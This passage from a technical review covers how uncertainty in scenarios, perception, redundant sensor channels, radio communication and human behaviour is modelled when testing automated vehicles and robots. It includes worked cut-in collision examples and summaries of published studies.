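Here `Uniform` picks one of the two listed speeds, and the mean gap becomes 21 m or 29 m accordingly.

In the DSL, a constraint such as `keep(gap in [10m..40m])` limits a parameter to an interval, and a tool then chooses a value that satisfies all the constraints. According to ASAM, the choice between several possible values is "arbitrary" and can, for example, be random. A tool that always picked 25 m and one that drew uniformly would both comply with the standard, but from the same file the first would report collisions in 0% of runs and the second in 11%. An earlier ASAM concept document for the DSL had planned a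 uniform default and a built-in normal distribution. The uniform default would have made tools agree, but every interval would then have implied that all its values were equally likely.

Version 2.2.0 still has no built-in distribution function (ASAM, 2026). Testers can add one through external code, and *Parameter distributions*, an annex to the specification, gives examples. Two companies that exchange a scenario then have to exchange the external code as well, or they will test different distributions under the same name. The annex's normal distribution is also easy to misread, because its "variance" argument has units of speed, which would suit a standard deviation. For the cut-in, reading the 5 in "mean 25, spread 5" as a variance would reduce the standard deviation to 2.2 m and the collision probability to about one in ten million.

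Both formats handle human and environment uncertainty best. They can vary the speeds, positions and types of vehicles, and one DSL example describes a snowstorm with a minimum wind speed. System and communication uncertainty take more work. A user can add a DSL field for camera noise or message delay, but the field has no effect unless the simulator contains a model that uses it.

### Uncertainty in models of the system

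Engineers also draw models of the system itself, showing its parts, the signals between them and its states. Notations that attach uncertainty to these models cover the sources of uncertainty that scenario languages handle poorly.

UncerTum, from the group that developed the U-Model, adds uncertainty labels to test models in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. Because UncerTum follows the U-Model, these labels can refer to any of the four sources. Adding them increased modelling time by 18.5% on average in four case studies. That seems a modest increase, but it covers only writing the uncertainties down, and finding data to quantify them can take far longer.

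PSUM, the Object Management Group's standard, is a *metamodel* that defines what entries a model of uncertainty may contain and how they relate, but does not define a notation. An uncertainty in PSUM can concern whether something occurs, what it contains or when it happens. Other entries record whether the uncertainty is periodic, persistent or sporadic, and whether more knowledge could remove it fully, partly or not at all. A separate "measurement" entry can hold numbers.

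*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* builds these entries into the SysML design language and tries them on seven case studies. One is an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The model marks the radar as a source of uncertainty because something could block it, and the lidar (a laser scanner) and cameras because their data may be too coarse. It then links the blocked radar to its effect on the decision software, which receives no signal and keeps waiting, and flags this as a high collision risk. Another case follows a message from a sender through a server to a subscriber, where any connection point along the way may not be working.

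System and communication uncertainty are therefore easy to express in this extension. Its labels could also describe human behaviour or the weather, but a SysML model has no ready-made traffic to apply them to. The labels do not generate tests either. The cruise-control example records that the radar may be blocked but gives no probability, so a tester would have to estimate one and build the blockage into a simulation. The labels also need to be applied carefully. The example classes the missing signal as epistemic, although the radar is blocked at random, which most testers would call aleatory. The seven cases show that the notation can describe many systems, but according to the paper, further evidence must confirm whether it helps engineers find or trace uncertainties.

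### Too many parameters

All these notations make it easy to add another uncertain parameter, but each one increases the computation needed. In the XML format, ranges with a step size produce every combination of values. Four parameters with ten values each give 10,000 concrete scenarios, and ten parameters give ten billion. Ito and Azumi's runs took roughly a minute and a half each, mostly for running and restarting the simulator and the driving software, so 10,000 runs would take about ten days on one such computer.

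Random sampling avoids the full grid, but each parameter still needs a distribution, and each distribution needs data. Ten parameters also form 45 pairs, any of which may be correlated, as gap and speed were. If the tester is searching for failures, every extra parameter enlarges the search space.

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much each parameter affects the result, so that testers can hold constant the ones that have little effect. In the cut-in example, all four quantities vary independently, with normal distributions around their earlier values. Here the result is the safety margin, which is the actual gap minus the gap the vehicle needs.

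| Parameter | Standard deviation | Share of the variation in the margin | Collision probability if fixed at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5 m | 80% | practically nil |
| Closing speed | 1 m/s | 15% | 1.2% |
| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 3% | 1.9% |
| Braking | 0.5 m/s² | 2% | 1.9% |

When all four parameters vary, the collision probability is 2.0%. Fixing the reaction time or the braking hardly changes it, so a tester short of time could fix those first. The closing speed accounts for only 15% of the variation, but a test that fixed it would miss two-fifths of the collisions. Ranking parameters by their share of the variation can therefore be misleading when the result depends on rare, extreme cases. It is safer to check how fixing each parameter changes the collision probability.

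A ranking also holds only for the ranges used to produce it. Braking looks unimportant here because the example assumes a dry road. On ice, where the vehicle might brake at only 2 m/s², it would need a gap of 30 m, and 84% of cut-ins would end in a collision. A team that had dropped braking from its scenarios because of the table would miss these collisions.

In *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Grosse and colleagues tested whether choosing parameters in this way helps to find dangerous scenarios. They note that testers need parameters to represent unpredictable factors such as the weather, but that too many parameters make testing less effective. Starting from a scenario specification, they use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strongly each parameter affects the scenario's criticality, then use an optimiser to search for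 critical cases.

They applied it to a motorway case study with three existing search methods, which differed in how *exploitative* they were, meaning how closely they stayed to the most dangerous scenarios found so far instead of trying new regions. Reducing the uncertainty from the parameters made some of the methods better at finding critical scenarios, and the parameter values the methods tried remained diverse. Diversity matters because finding many near-copies of one crash is little more useful than finding it once.

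The gain did not extend to every method, and the evidence comes from a single motorway case, so a team would have to repeat the comparison with its own search method and scenarios. Finding more critical scenarios is also a different goal from estimating how often they occur, so a parameter that an optimiser can safely ignore may still belong in the risk estimate, as closing speed does in the cut-in.

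## Uncertainty in the system under test

In most versions of the cut-in so far, the automated vehicle has reacted after exactly 0.5 s and braked at exactly 6 m/s². Real vehicles are less consistent. If this one takes 1.0 s to react, the gap shrinks by 10 m before braking starts, and the vehicle needs 10 + 8.3 = 18.3 m to avoid a collision. About 9.1% of cut-ins are shorter than that, compared with 1.0% before. Weaker brakes also raise the figure:

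| Reaction delay | Braking | Gap needed | Cut-ins that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 13.3 m | 1.0% |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 15.0 m | 2.3% |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 18.3 m | 9.1% |
| 1.0 s | 5 m/s² | 20.0 m | 15.9% |

The collision probability depends on how the delay varies, not just on its average. Suppose the vehicle's delay is 1.0 s in one cut-in out of ten and 0.5 s in the rest. The collision probability is then 1.8%, and half of the collisions occur in the slow tenth of cut-ins. A tester who used the average delay of 0.55 s would get 1.3%.

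Delay can arise anywhere between the sensors and the brakes. The sensors record the scene, and perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A planner then chooses a path, and the actuators (steering, motor and brakes) carry it out. The perception software can miss another car, get its position or speed wrong, or report one that does not exist. To avoid braking for a car that does not exist, many systems wait for several consistent detections, which adds delay.

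Most perception software is a neural network, which can behave differently on input unlike its training examples. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) moved published object detectors to vehicles they had not been trained for and tested a way to adapt them. With the adapted detectors, one planner succeeded in more simulated drives, mainly because it collided less often. A second planner succeeded in only 56.8% of drives even when it received the true positions of the objects in view, so better perception alone could not have made it safe.

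### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The EU regulation's split between functional and operational safety applies to the slow reaction too. If an overheated processor causes the delay, it is a *fault*, because a part does not do what its specification requires. If the software is specified to wait for too many detections before braking, the delay is a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. Both cause the same collisions, but a new processor would fix only the fault.

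The car industry has separate standards for faults (ISO 26262) and functional insufficiencies (ISO 21448). In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (SIFAD), Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW combined the two for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They argue that under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they find, which cannot work for perception. For example, if the system must detect every pedestrian within 50 m and estimate their position along the road to within 1 m, extensive testing will always turn up violations.

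SIFAD assigns probabilities to functional insufficiencies and uses them in a simulation. For hardware faults, it uses failure rates from databases and tests. It assigns no probability to software bugs because no method for estimating one is widely accepted. Instead, it relies on strict development rules to make bugs rare enough, so its simulated risk does not include them.

Some faults are hard to tell from insufficiencies. If a knock shifts a camera slightly, the software places objects in the wrong position. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that with such calibration faults, each sensor still appears healthy.

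### Two ways to simulate imperfect perception

A simulator has the exact position of every car. If it passes these positions straight to the planner, the simulated vehicle has perfect perception, and the test leaves out most of the uncertainty in the system.

One remedy is to simulate the raw sensor signals. The simulator generates camera images and lidar points, and the real perception software processes them and makes mistakes, including ones nobody anticipated. This takes a lot of computing power. The mistakes may also differ from those on the road, since simulated camera images scored only 0.21 for similarity to real ones (1 means identical) in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). However, a few real drives in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) confirmed the loss of performance seen in simulation.

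The alternative is a *perception error model*, a statistical model of a perception system's mistakes. It takes the true list of objects, adds errors like those of the real system, and passes the result to the planner:

perceived world = true world + error

Simulation with an error model needs no images, so it runs much faster. In *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022), such a model missed objects in a simulator much as the real lidar detector did. However, an error model produces only the kinds of error its makers put into it.

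### Building an error model

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built an error model from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, and people have marked the true positions of objects twice a second. They replayed the sensor recordings through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and compared its output with the true positions.

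The comparison requires a rule for matching detections to objects. Piazzoni and colleagues allowed matches up to 10 m apart. A car reported 9 m from its true position therefore counts as detected with a large position error, whereas under a stricter rule it would count as one missed car and one false detection.

They then sorted the results by the conditions that affect perception. They divided the area around the vehicle into zones, using rings 10 m wide and sectors of 30 degrees, and split each zone into four levels of visibility according to how much of the object was in view. For every combination of zone and visibility, the model has seven parameters:

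- Two describe detection: the chance of detecting an object that the system detected at the previous step, and the chance of detecting one that it missed.
- Five describe position errors: the average and spread of the error in distance, the average and spread of the error in angle, and the correlation between the two errors.

For each object in the simulator, the model looks up its zone and visibility, samples whether the system detects it, and if so samples a position error. For example, a car that cuts in at 25 m in full view falls in the forward zone between 20 m and 30 m. If the model samples a distance error of +4%, the planner receives a distance of 26 m.

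A grid out to 100 m would have 120 zones and 480 combinations, so 3,360 parameters. Many combinations contain few recorded objects, so Piazzoni and colleagues pull each estimate towards those of neighbouring zones, more strongly where data is scarce. Their model does not include weather, although they name it as a possible extension. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports that an earlier model of theirs did make errors depend on weather. Adding three weather classes to the newer model would triple the number of parameters and leave fewer recorded objects for each combination.

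Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one version to the front camera, one to the lidar, and one to the camera, lidar and radar together. They ran each 500 times in three simulated situations. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the camera-only vehicle came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. The other two versions never did, although zero cases in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The camera-only version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but in the wrong place, so the problem did not show in its detection rate. The result applies to one camera and one version of Apollo, not to camera-based driving in general.

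The model also produces no false detections, because it only adds errors to objects that exist. It therefore cannot show how often the vehicle would brake for objects that are not there.

### Why errors must persist from frame to frame

Real misses come in runs, because whatever hid an object in one frame usually still hides it in the next. A simpler model that gives each object a fixed chance of being missed and draws again in every frame leaves this out. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed. The answer depends on how the misses are spread, since missing one frame in 60 could mean brief gaps or a full minute without detection every hour.

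Suppose the vehicle in the cut-in looks for the other car ten times a second and misses it in 10% of frames. It reacts 0.5 s after the first detection, so every missed frame before that adds 0.1 s of delay and 1 m to the gap it needs. Two models can share the same 10% miss rate:

| Model of missed frames | Chance that the first five frames all miss the car | Cut-ins that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|
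| Independent | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| A miss follows a miss 80% of the time | 4.1% | 2.4% |

The vehicle seems almost as safe as one with perfect detection when its missed detections are independent, but more than twice as many cut-ins end in a collision when they are persistent.

Assuming that misses are independent can also make a vehicle look worse than it is. If the software waited for three detections in a row, the detector would miss at least one of the first three frames in 27% of cut-ins if misses were independent, but in only 14% if they were persistent.

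The two detection parameters in the model by Piazzoni and colleagues create this persistence. They define a two-state *Markov chain*, in which the chance of a detection depends only on whether the system detected the object one step earlier. nuScenes gives true positions only every half second, so the fitted chain cannot describe shorter dropouts, although half a second is already as long as the vehicle's whole reaction time. The model also draws a new position error at every step, so the errors partly cancel out when the software tracks a car over time. Only the average error in each zone lasts, and no error stays with one particular car. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats lasting bias separately from measurement noise and random jumps.

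### How well error models match real detectors

According to Piazzoni and colleagues, an error model is valid if the vehicle behaves much as it would with the real perception system. Checking this properly for a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests. Comparing only the errors is an easier but weaker check.

Some evidence lies between the two. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, trained a neural network to imitate three camera-based detectors, taking into account the whole scene and not one object at a time. They gave a planner first the real detections and then the imitated ones, and counted how often its planned path for the next three seconds hit something:

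| Detector | Collisions with real detections | Collisions with imitated detections |
|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% |

The averages are close, but the test is *open-loop*, meaning that the vehicle never drives the planned path. One error therefore cannot lead to another by putting the vehicle in a worse position. The collisions may also happen in different scenes, even though the averages are similar.

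Modelling false detections brought the imitation closer to the original detector. Hanselmann and colleagues compared the precision (the share of reported objects that are real) of the imitated and original detections. For DETR3D, the two differed by 0.038 with their full model and by 0.051 without the part that generates most false detections. The difference was 0.082 for a simple model that used the same error distribution in every scene.

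A search for plausible errors that would make the planner crash raised the collision rate with the imitated BEVFormer from 3.36% to 6.20%. The errors in the successful attacks were no larger than the real detector's usual errors, so the size of an error is a poor guide to its danger. Because the search looked for failures, 6.20% is not an estimate of the real collision rate.

Error models are much less accurate when testers fit them to one dataset and use them on another. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) fitted an error profile to 46,469 object outcomes from KITTI, an older driving dataset. The profile predicted that a detector's full mode would find 34 percentage points more objects than its low-compute mode, but the difference in the study's own tests was 12 points. The profile also overstated how much the planners would gain from the full mode. A manufacturer would therefore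 need to refit an error model for each new sensor set or ODD and check it against the real detector under those conditions.

### SIFAD: from component errors to a risk estimate

SIFAD applies the same idea to a complete safety assessment. It starts with *hazard scenarios*, types of situation in which the vehicle's behaviour could cause harm. In a worked example by Werling and colleagues, whose figures are illustrative, another vehicle has stopped partly in the automated vehicle's lane. This happens once in 50 hours, and a collision kills someone one time in ten. If the manufacturer accepts one death per billion hours from this scenario, the system may fail in at most

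10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of these encounters, or one in two million. Showing this directly would take about two million successful trials, which is not feasible even on a test track.

The design therefore uses three channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, that each decide separately whether to brake. The vehicle brakes hard if at least two request it, so a single channel cannot on its own prevent braking by missing an obstacle or trigger it by detecting one that isn't there.

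The team then measures each channel in the scenario itself, because a stationary car may be harder to detect than a moving one. Suppose the channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which avoids declaring a channel perfect because it has not failed yet. The estimates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is

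p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the vehicle as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times as many. That figure is still about twenty times the limit in the example, so the channels would have to improve or the team would need more data.

A channel can also detect the obstacle late. SIFAD describes this by the distance at which each channel first locates the obstacle accurately enough, and fits a statistical model of how that distance depends on scenario features such as the vehicle's speed. The *stochastic simulation* then draws many random encounters from these models and calculates the collision speed and injury risk in each.

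For the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a rate of severe or fatal injuries of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The example's rate for human drivers across all scenarios is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Most of the risk came from high speeds. The team decided against lowering the system's top speed because drivers could then use the system much less often. Instead, they limited how much faster the vehicle could travel than traffic in the next lane.

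### When redundant channels fail together

The estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ assumes that the channels fail independently. Two independent channels that each fail with probability p both fail with probability p², which is why separate sensing systems are attractive. Werling and colleagues give cases where this assumption does not hold. For example, radar and lidar can both struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, and rain can lengthen the braking distance while shortening the detection distance.

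In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 objects from nuScenes and recorded which of them found each object. The camera missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar missed 39.8%. Both missed 31%, compared with the 21% expected if the misses were independent. For cars, both missed 23%, compared with 12% under independence.

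These rates are high because the data includes distant and largely hidden objects, so they do not apply to a car cutting in 20 m ahead. Distance does not explain all of the overlap. Between 10 m and 30 m, both detectors missed the same 19.7% of objects, compared with the 13.2% expected if their misses were independent.

Separate training does not guarantee independent errors either. In preliminary experiments, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that the errors of neural networks can be correlated even when the networks process different data. The experiments used images of digits, not real road sensor data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* also describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines its sensors, which can make the combination fail even if every sensor is working.

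Shared failures are also hard to find by testing. Suppose two of the three channels fail together for a common reason in one encounter out of 10,000. The system fails at least that often, which is about nine times the rate estimated by assuming the channels fail independently. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case, so data that gives good estimates of each channel's failure rate provides almost no information about whether the channels fail together.

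Engineers can look for the common causes of sensor failures. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the data by each known cause and estimating the failure rates separately, for example for stationary and moving obstacles. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses the conditions under which sensors are reliable. Its emergency braking system takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if the air is free of rain and snow. When both conditions hold, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, and Vin and colleagues can prove this without testing. They use their simulation runs for the remaining conditions, which could include a motorcycle cutting in during snowfall. The proof depends on the makers' guarantees being true.

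In the cut-in, suppose each of three channels reacts after 1.0 s in 10% of cases and after 0.5 s otherwise, and the vehicle brakes once two of them have reacted:

| How the late reactions are related | Cut-ins in which the vehicle reacts late | Cut-ins that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Half of each channel's late reactions have a cause that delays all three | 5.8% | 1.5% |
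| All three channels are always late together | 10% | 1.8% |

In the last row, the collision probability is the same as for a vehicle with only one channel.

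## Uncertainty in communication

Many autonomous systems also act on information they receive by radio. Cooperating vehicles signal each other when they brake or change lanes, robot teams exchange messages to divide up their work, and drones often receive commands from a remote pilot. A driverless car that gets stuck may send video to a remote assistant and wait for guidance. Better onboard sensors cannot supply information that exists only at the other end of the link.

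Messages can be lost, delayed by varying amounts or delivered out of order, in which case a receiver that ignores timestamps overwrites a new position with an old one. During an outage, no messages get through. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) describes a drone that flies behind a tall building, loses contact with its operator and hovers until its battery runs out. To test robot teams under such conditions, the scenario language of Peleska and colleagues lets a test add or remove a robot or change a connection during a mission.

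A working link can also carry wrong information. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing safety functions in connected cars, distinguishes stale messages, which a receiver can recognise by their timestamps, from messages that are fresh but wrong. For example, a traffic light's transmitter may still report green, with a current timestamp, after the light has turned red. The framework also counts silence as a failure, because a car without a radio sends nothing, and a receiver that relies on messages then treats the road as empty. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem with drones flown over 5G mobile networks, where the link can look healthy while commands arrive too late to be useful.

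### Models of delay and loss

Suppose the car that cuts in announces its move ten times a second, and the automated vehicle reacts 0.5 s after the first announcement it receives. Each announcement lost before that one delays the reaction by 0.1 s and adds 1 m to the 13.3 m gap the vehicle needs.

The simplest model of a link is a *fixed delay*. If every message arrives 0.1 s late, the vehicle needs 14.3 m, and 1.6% of cut-ins end in a collision instead of 1.0%. With a *delay distribution*, the tester draws a delay for each message and must also decide whether the delays are correlated. If one in ten messages, chosen at random, takes 1 s and the rest arrive immediately, the average delay is still 0.1 s, but the slow messages do little harm because the next message usually arrives before them. If congestion instead delays every message by 1 s in one cut-in out of ten, the collision probability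 rises to 4.6%.

Loss works the same way. Under *independent loss*, each message has the same chance of disappearing, whatever happened to the one before. In the *Gilbert–Elliott model*, the link switches at random between a good and a bad state. In the simplest version, every message gets through in the good state and none in the bad state. Let p be the chance that a good link turns bad by the next message, and r the chance that a bad link recovers. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) gives the long-run loss rate L and the average number of messages lost in a row, B, as

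L = p / (p + r) and B = 1 / r

A tester who has measured the loss rate L and the mean burst length B can calculate the probabilities of moving from the bad state to the good state, r = 1/B, and from good to bad, p = L·r / (1 − L). Some versions of the model let a few messages through in the bad state, as in *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (2020), or lose a few in the good state, as in *Analysis of Stochastic Switched Systems with Application to Networked Control* (2017).

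Suppose the link in the cut-in scenario loses 10% of messages. If losses are independent, the probability that three given consecutive messages are all lost is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If each loss is followed by another with probability 0.7, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9%, almost fifty times as high. In this second case, a loss follows a received message with probability p = 0.033, a received message follows a loss with probability r = 0.3, and the average run of losses is 3.3 messages long.

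| Radio link | Cut-ins that end in a collision |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0% |
| Every message 0.1 s late | 1.6% |
| One message in ten 1 s late, at random | 1.1% |
| All messages 1 s late in one cut-in out of ten | 4.6% |
| 10% of messages lost, independently | 1.1% |
| 10% of messages lost, with a 70% chance that another loss follows | 1.6% |

All three delayed links have the same average delay, and both lossy links have the same loss rate, so a tester cannot determine which row applies from a radio log that records only averages. The log also has to record how long the bad periods last. Bad periods are to be expected on the road because a truck between two radios can block the signal for as long as it stays there. *Modeling the Evolution of Line-of-Sight Blockage for V2V Channels* (2016) reviews two-state models of this effect.

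The table assumes that the vehicle has no other way to notice the lane change. If its own sensors trigger the same reaction at most 0.5 s after the first announcement, clustered losses cause collisions in 1.3% of cut-ins instead of 1.6%.

Clustering also makes the obvious remedy, sending every message twice, less effective. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested this remedy with four simulated agents that had to reach waypoints sent by a coordinator. With 80% independent loss, a second copy cut the effective loss to 0.8² = 64%, and the share of waypoints reached rose from 10.0% to 21.9%. Repetition still helped when losses came in bursts. In the cut-in example, though, the chance of losing two consecutive copies is 7% under clustered loss, compared with 1% under independent loss.

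### Attacks have no natural frequency

A tester can estimate how often a link degrades by chance by driving through the ODD with a radio and logging which messages arrive. This does not work for attacks, because attackers choose when to interfere. If someone jams the radio for the first second of a cut-in, the vehicle needs a gap of 23.3 m and 37% of such cut-ins end in a collision, but that second would barely change the loss rate measured over the day.

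*Analysis of Stochastic Switched Systems* shows that one model can include both jamming and random failures, which is useful for studying a controller. To estimate risk, the tester has to separate them because only random failures have a rate to multiply by. The tester can still report what happens if an attack occurs, as with the 37% figure.

*Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) takes this conditional approach. Its experiments combine a real car, simulated traffic and real radio equipment, and deliberately delay the messages that the car uses to follow another vehicle. As a defence, vehicles also send their planned movements, and the receiver uses the timestamps to align the plan with the current time. This made car-following more resilient to the delays tested.

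### Age of information

Delay and loss both leave the receiver with old data, and one quantity measures their combined effect. The *age of information* is the time since the sender generated the most recent update that the receiver has. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits the idea to Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012). If the sender generated that update at time u, its age at time t is

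Δ(t) = t − u

Suppose another car sends its position every 0.1 s and each message takes 0.05 s to arrive. The latest position data is then 0.05 s old when it arrives and 0.15 s old just before the next message. If three messages in a row are lost, its age reaches 0.45 s. Wu and colleagues set age limits for the functions they test, including 0.3 s for a forward collision warning and 0.5 s for a warning about crossing traffic. After three losses, the data would therefore be too old for the collision warning but not for the crossing warning.

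The age of the data also indicates how wrong it can be. At 20 m/s, the other car travels 9 m in 0.45 s. A receiver can correct for this movement by assuming constant speed. If the other car started braking at 6 m/s² just after its last successful message, the corrected position would be off by only 0.6 m.

The age of a message does not show whether its content is correct. *Age of Changed Information* (2021) discusses measures that consider content as well as age, including the "age of incorrect information", which grows only while the receiver's information is wrong. A simulator can calculate this measure because it has the true state, which a vehicle on the road lacks.

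### Connecting a network simulator to a traffic simulator

A traffic or robot simulator usually delivers every message instantly. To include the link, testers can run a network model alongside it and let the two exchange data. Wu and colleagues do this in steps of 50 ms. In each step, the traffic simulator supplies the positions of all vehicles and transmitters, and the network model calculates the signal strength of each link:

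signal strength = transmit power − 10·n·log₁₀(distance) − loss from buildings

Here n describes how quickly the signal fades with distance. A weaker signal means a longer delay and a lower chance of delivery. The model then determines which messages arrive and applies any faults the tester has chosen. The vehicle acts on what it has received, and the traffic simulator moves all road users forward by one step.

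*5G-NetBotSim* (Golmohammadi, Garuda and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with working 5G software, connected to a robot simulator through a virtual radio. The software schedules and encodes messages as a real network would, which a simple delay model does not. In one test, a robot followed 2 m behind another using position updates sent ten times a second. Its average error was 0.558 m on a poor channel and 0.460 m on a good one. The test used only two robots and no real radio waves, so it shows how the software behaves but not how signals spread through a building.

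Coupling can introduce errors of its own:

- **Time.** With 50 ms steps, a message that takes 5 ms and one that takes 45 ms may both take effect at the next step. A mismatch in speed is worse. If the robot simulator slows to half of real time while the network software does not, a delay of 100 ms lasts only 50 ms for the simulated robot.
- **Geometry.** The two simulators may need separate descriptions of the same place. *Coupled Control and Wireless World Models for Resilient Remote Robotic Control* (2026) had to convert its robot scene into another format for the radio simulator. A wall that goes missing in the conversion would still stop the robot but not the signal.
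- **Parameters.** Wu and colleagues found that reducing the assumed signal loss inside buildings from 5 to 1 decibel per metre raised radio coverage of the roads in one simulated town from 47.7% to 95.8%. Changing the transmit power by 10 decibels in either direction moved it by less than four percentage points. Labels can mislead too. The network emulator in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* uses its "loss rate" setting as p, so a setting of 1% produces an expected loss of 2.78% in one of its profiles.
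- **Feedback.** Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, simulate groups of vehicles that drive close together, and can take in a sequence of losses produced by a network simulator. This is simple and repeatable, but a sequence recorded beforehand cannot change when the vehicles brake and bunch up.

Traffic affects the radio link between vehicles, and this feedback can change the collision risk. *CooperScene* (2026) measured such links and found that loss and delay fluctuate as vehicles move, interfere with one another and compete for the channel. In the earlier version of the cut-in, half of the cut-ins happen in dense traffic, where gaps are shorter. With clustered losses of 10% in all traffic, 0.9% of cut-ins end in a collision. If dense traffic loses 20% of messages and light traffic none, the overall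 loss rate is still 10%, but 1.6% of cut-ins end in a collision.

### Tests that varied the link

The effect of a poor communication link depends on how quickly the situation changes. Krátký, Pěnička and colleagues (2025), in *RVC-NMPC*, simulated four drones that started around a circle and flew to the opposite side, using each other's reported position and speed to avoid collisions. They delayed the reports by up to 400 ms, reduced their frequency to as few as two per second, and ran 100 flights for each combination. The drones coped with delays of up to 50 ms and with ten reports per second. Collisions increased significantly at delays above 100 ms and at lower frequencies.

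With a delay of 0.1 s and ten reports per second, the age of information can reach 0.2 s. In that time, a drone with the speed and acceleration limits that Krátký and colleagues used in their main performance test, 20 m/s and 40 m/s², can travel 4 m and change its speed by 8 m/s.

Other drones tolerated far longer delays. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) simulated 150 drones with delays of 1 to 5 s. In two scenarios, the success rate fell only from about 0.96 to just above 0.92. It fell noticeably further when drones flew straight at each other and had less time to react. A delay limit is therefore only meaningful for a stated scenario.

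A message may also matter less if the receiver has other information. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) tested cooperating cars at a simulated junction, delaying the messages about their intentions by 30 to 180 ms or dropping 10% to 50% of them. This barely affected collisions. The cars still received each other's current state, with a delay of 60 ms and 3% loss, so the test does not show that they could cope without a communication link.

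To check whether the communication link caused a failure, Wu and colleagues ran each scenario with one vehicle acting on the messages and a copy acting on the true state of the world. They counted a failure only if the first vehicle behaved unsafely and the copy did not. Of 50 scenarios designed around communication faults, only 7 produced such a failure. Most late or missing messages did no harm because the software detected or tolerated them, whereas wrong information that looked current was more likely to affect the vehicle.

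Searching for more dangerous settings and using a language model to rewrite ineffective tests then raised the number to 32 out of 50. Much of the search ran on a simplified simulator, and because the search targeted failures, this result is not a failure rate.

In a separate test, the first of three cars braked hard while out of radio range of the third and hidden from it by the second. When the second car relayed the warning, the third began braking 1.49 s after the first, and none of ten runs ended in a collision. Without the relay, the third car began braking after 3.52 s, and seven of ten runs ended in a collision. When the second car had no radio, nine of ten did. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the difference between seven and nine collisions is due to chance, but enough to show that the relay helped.

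Real communication links can be much worse than simulated ones. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, developed a collision-avoidance system for drones in a simulator with a perfect link, then flew eight drones outdoors. Each drone broadcast the region it could reach in the next 4 s and braked if that region overlapped with another drone's. Messages took 0.3 to 0.6 s on average, and only about 60% arrived.

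Phillips and colleagues calculated that at least one of five messages would get through with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. That holds only if losses are independent. If each loss were followed by another with probability 0.7, as in the cut-in, the probability would be 90%.

The drones nevertheless detected all 140 collisions that the team tried to force, on average 3.2 s in advance. Even if the attempts were independent, the drones could still miss up to about 2% of collisions. The test may also have been easier than a typical encounter because the team sent all the drones to the same point. In an eight-drone flight, a message from any of the other seven could have triggered a drone's brakes.

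## Uncertainty in human behaviour

The cut-in models so far all use a gap distribution that does not depend on the automated vehicle. Independence is a reasonable assumption for rain, which the vehicle does not affect, but the other driver sees the vehicle and chooses a gap based on how they expect it to behave. If the manufacturer changes the braking software, drivers may change their gaps too, so earlier recordings may no longer be representative.

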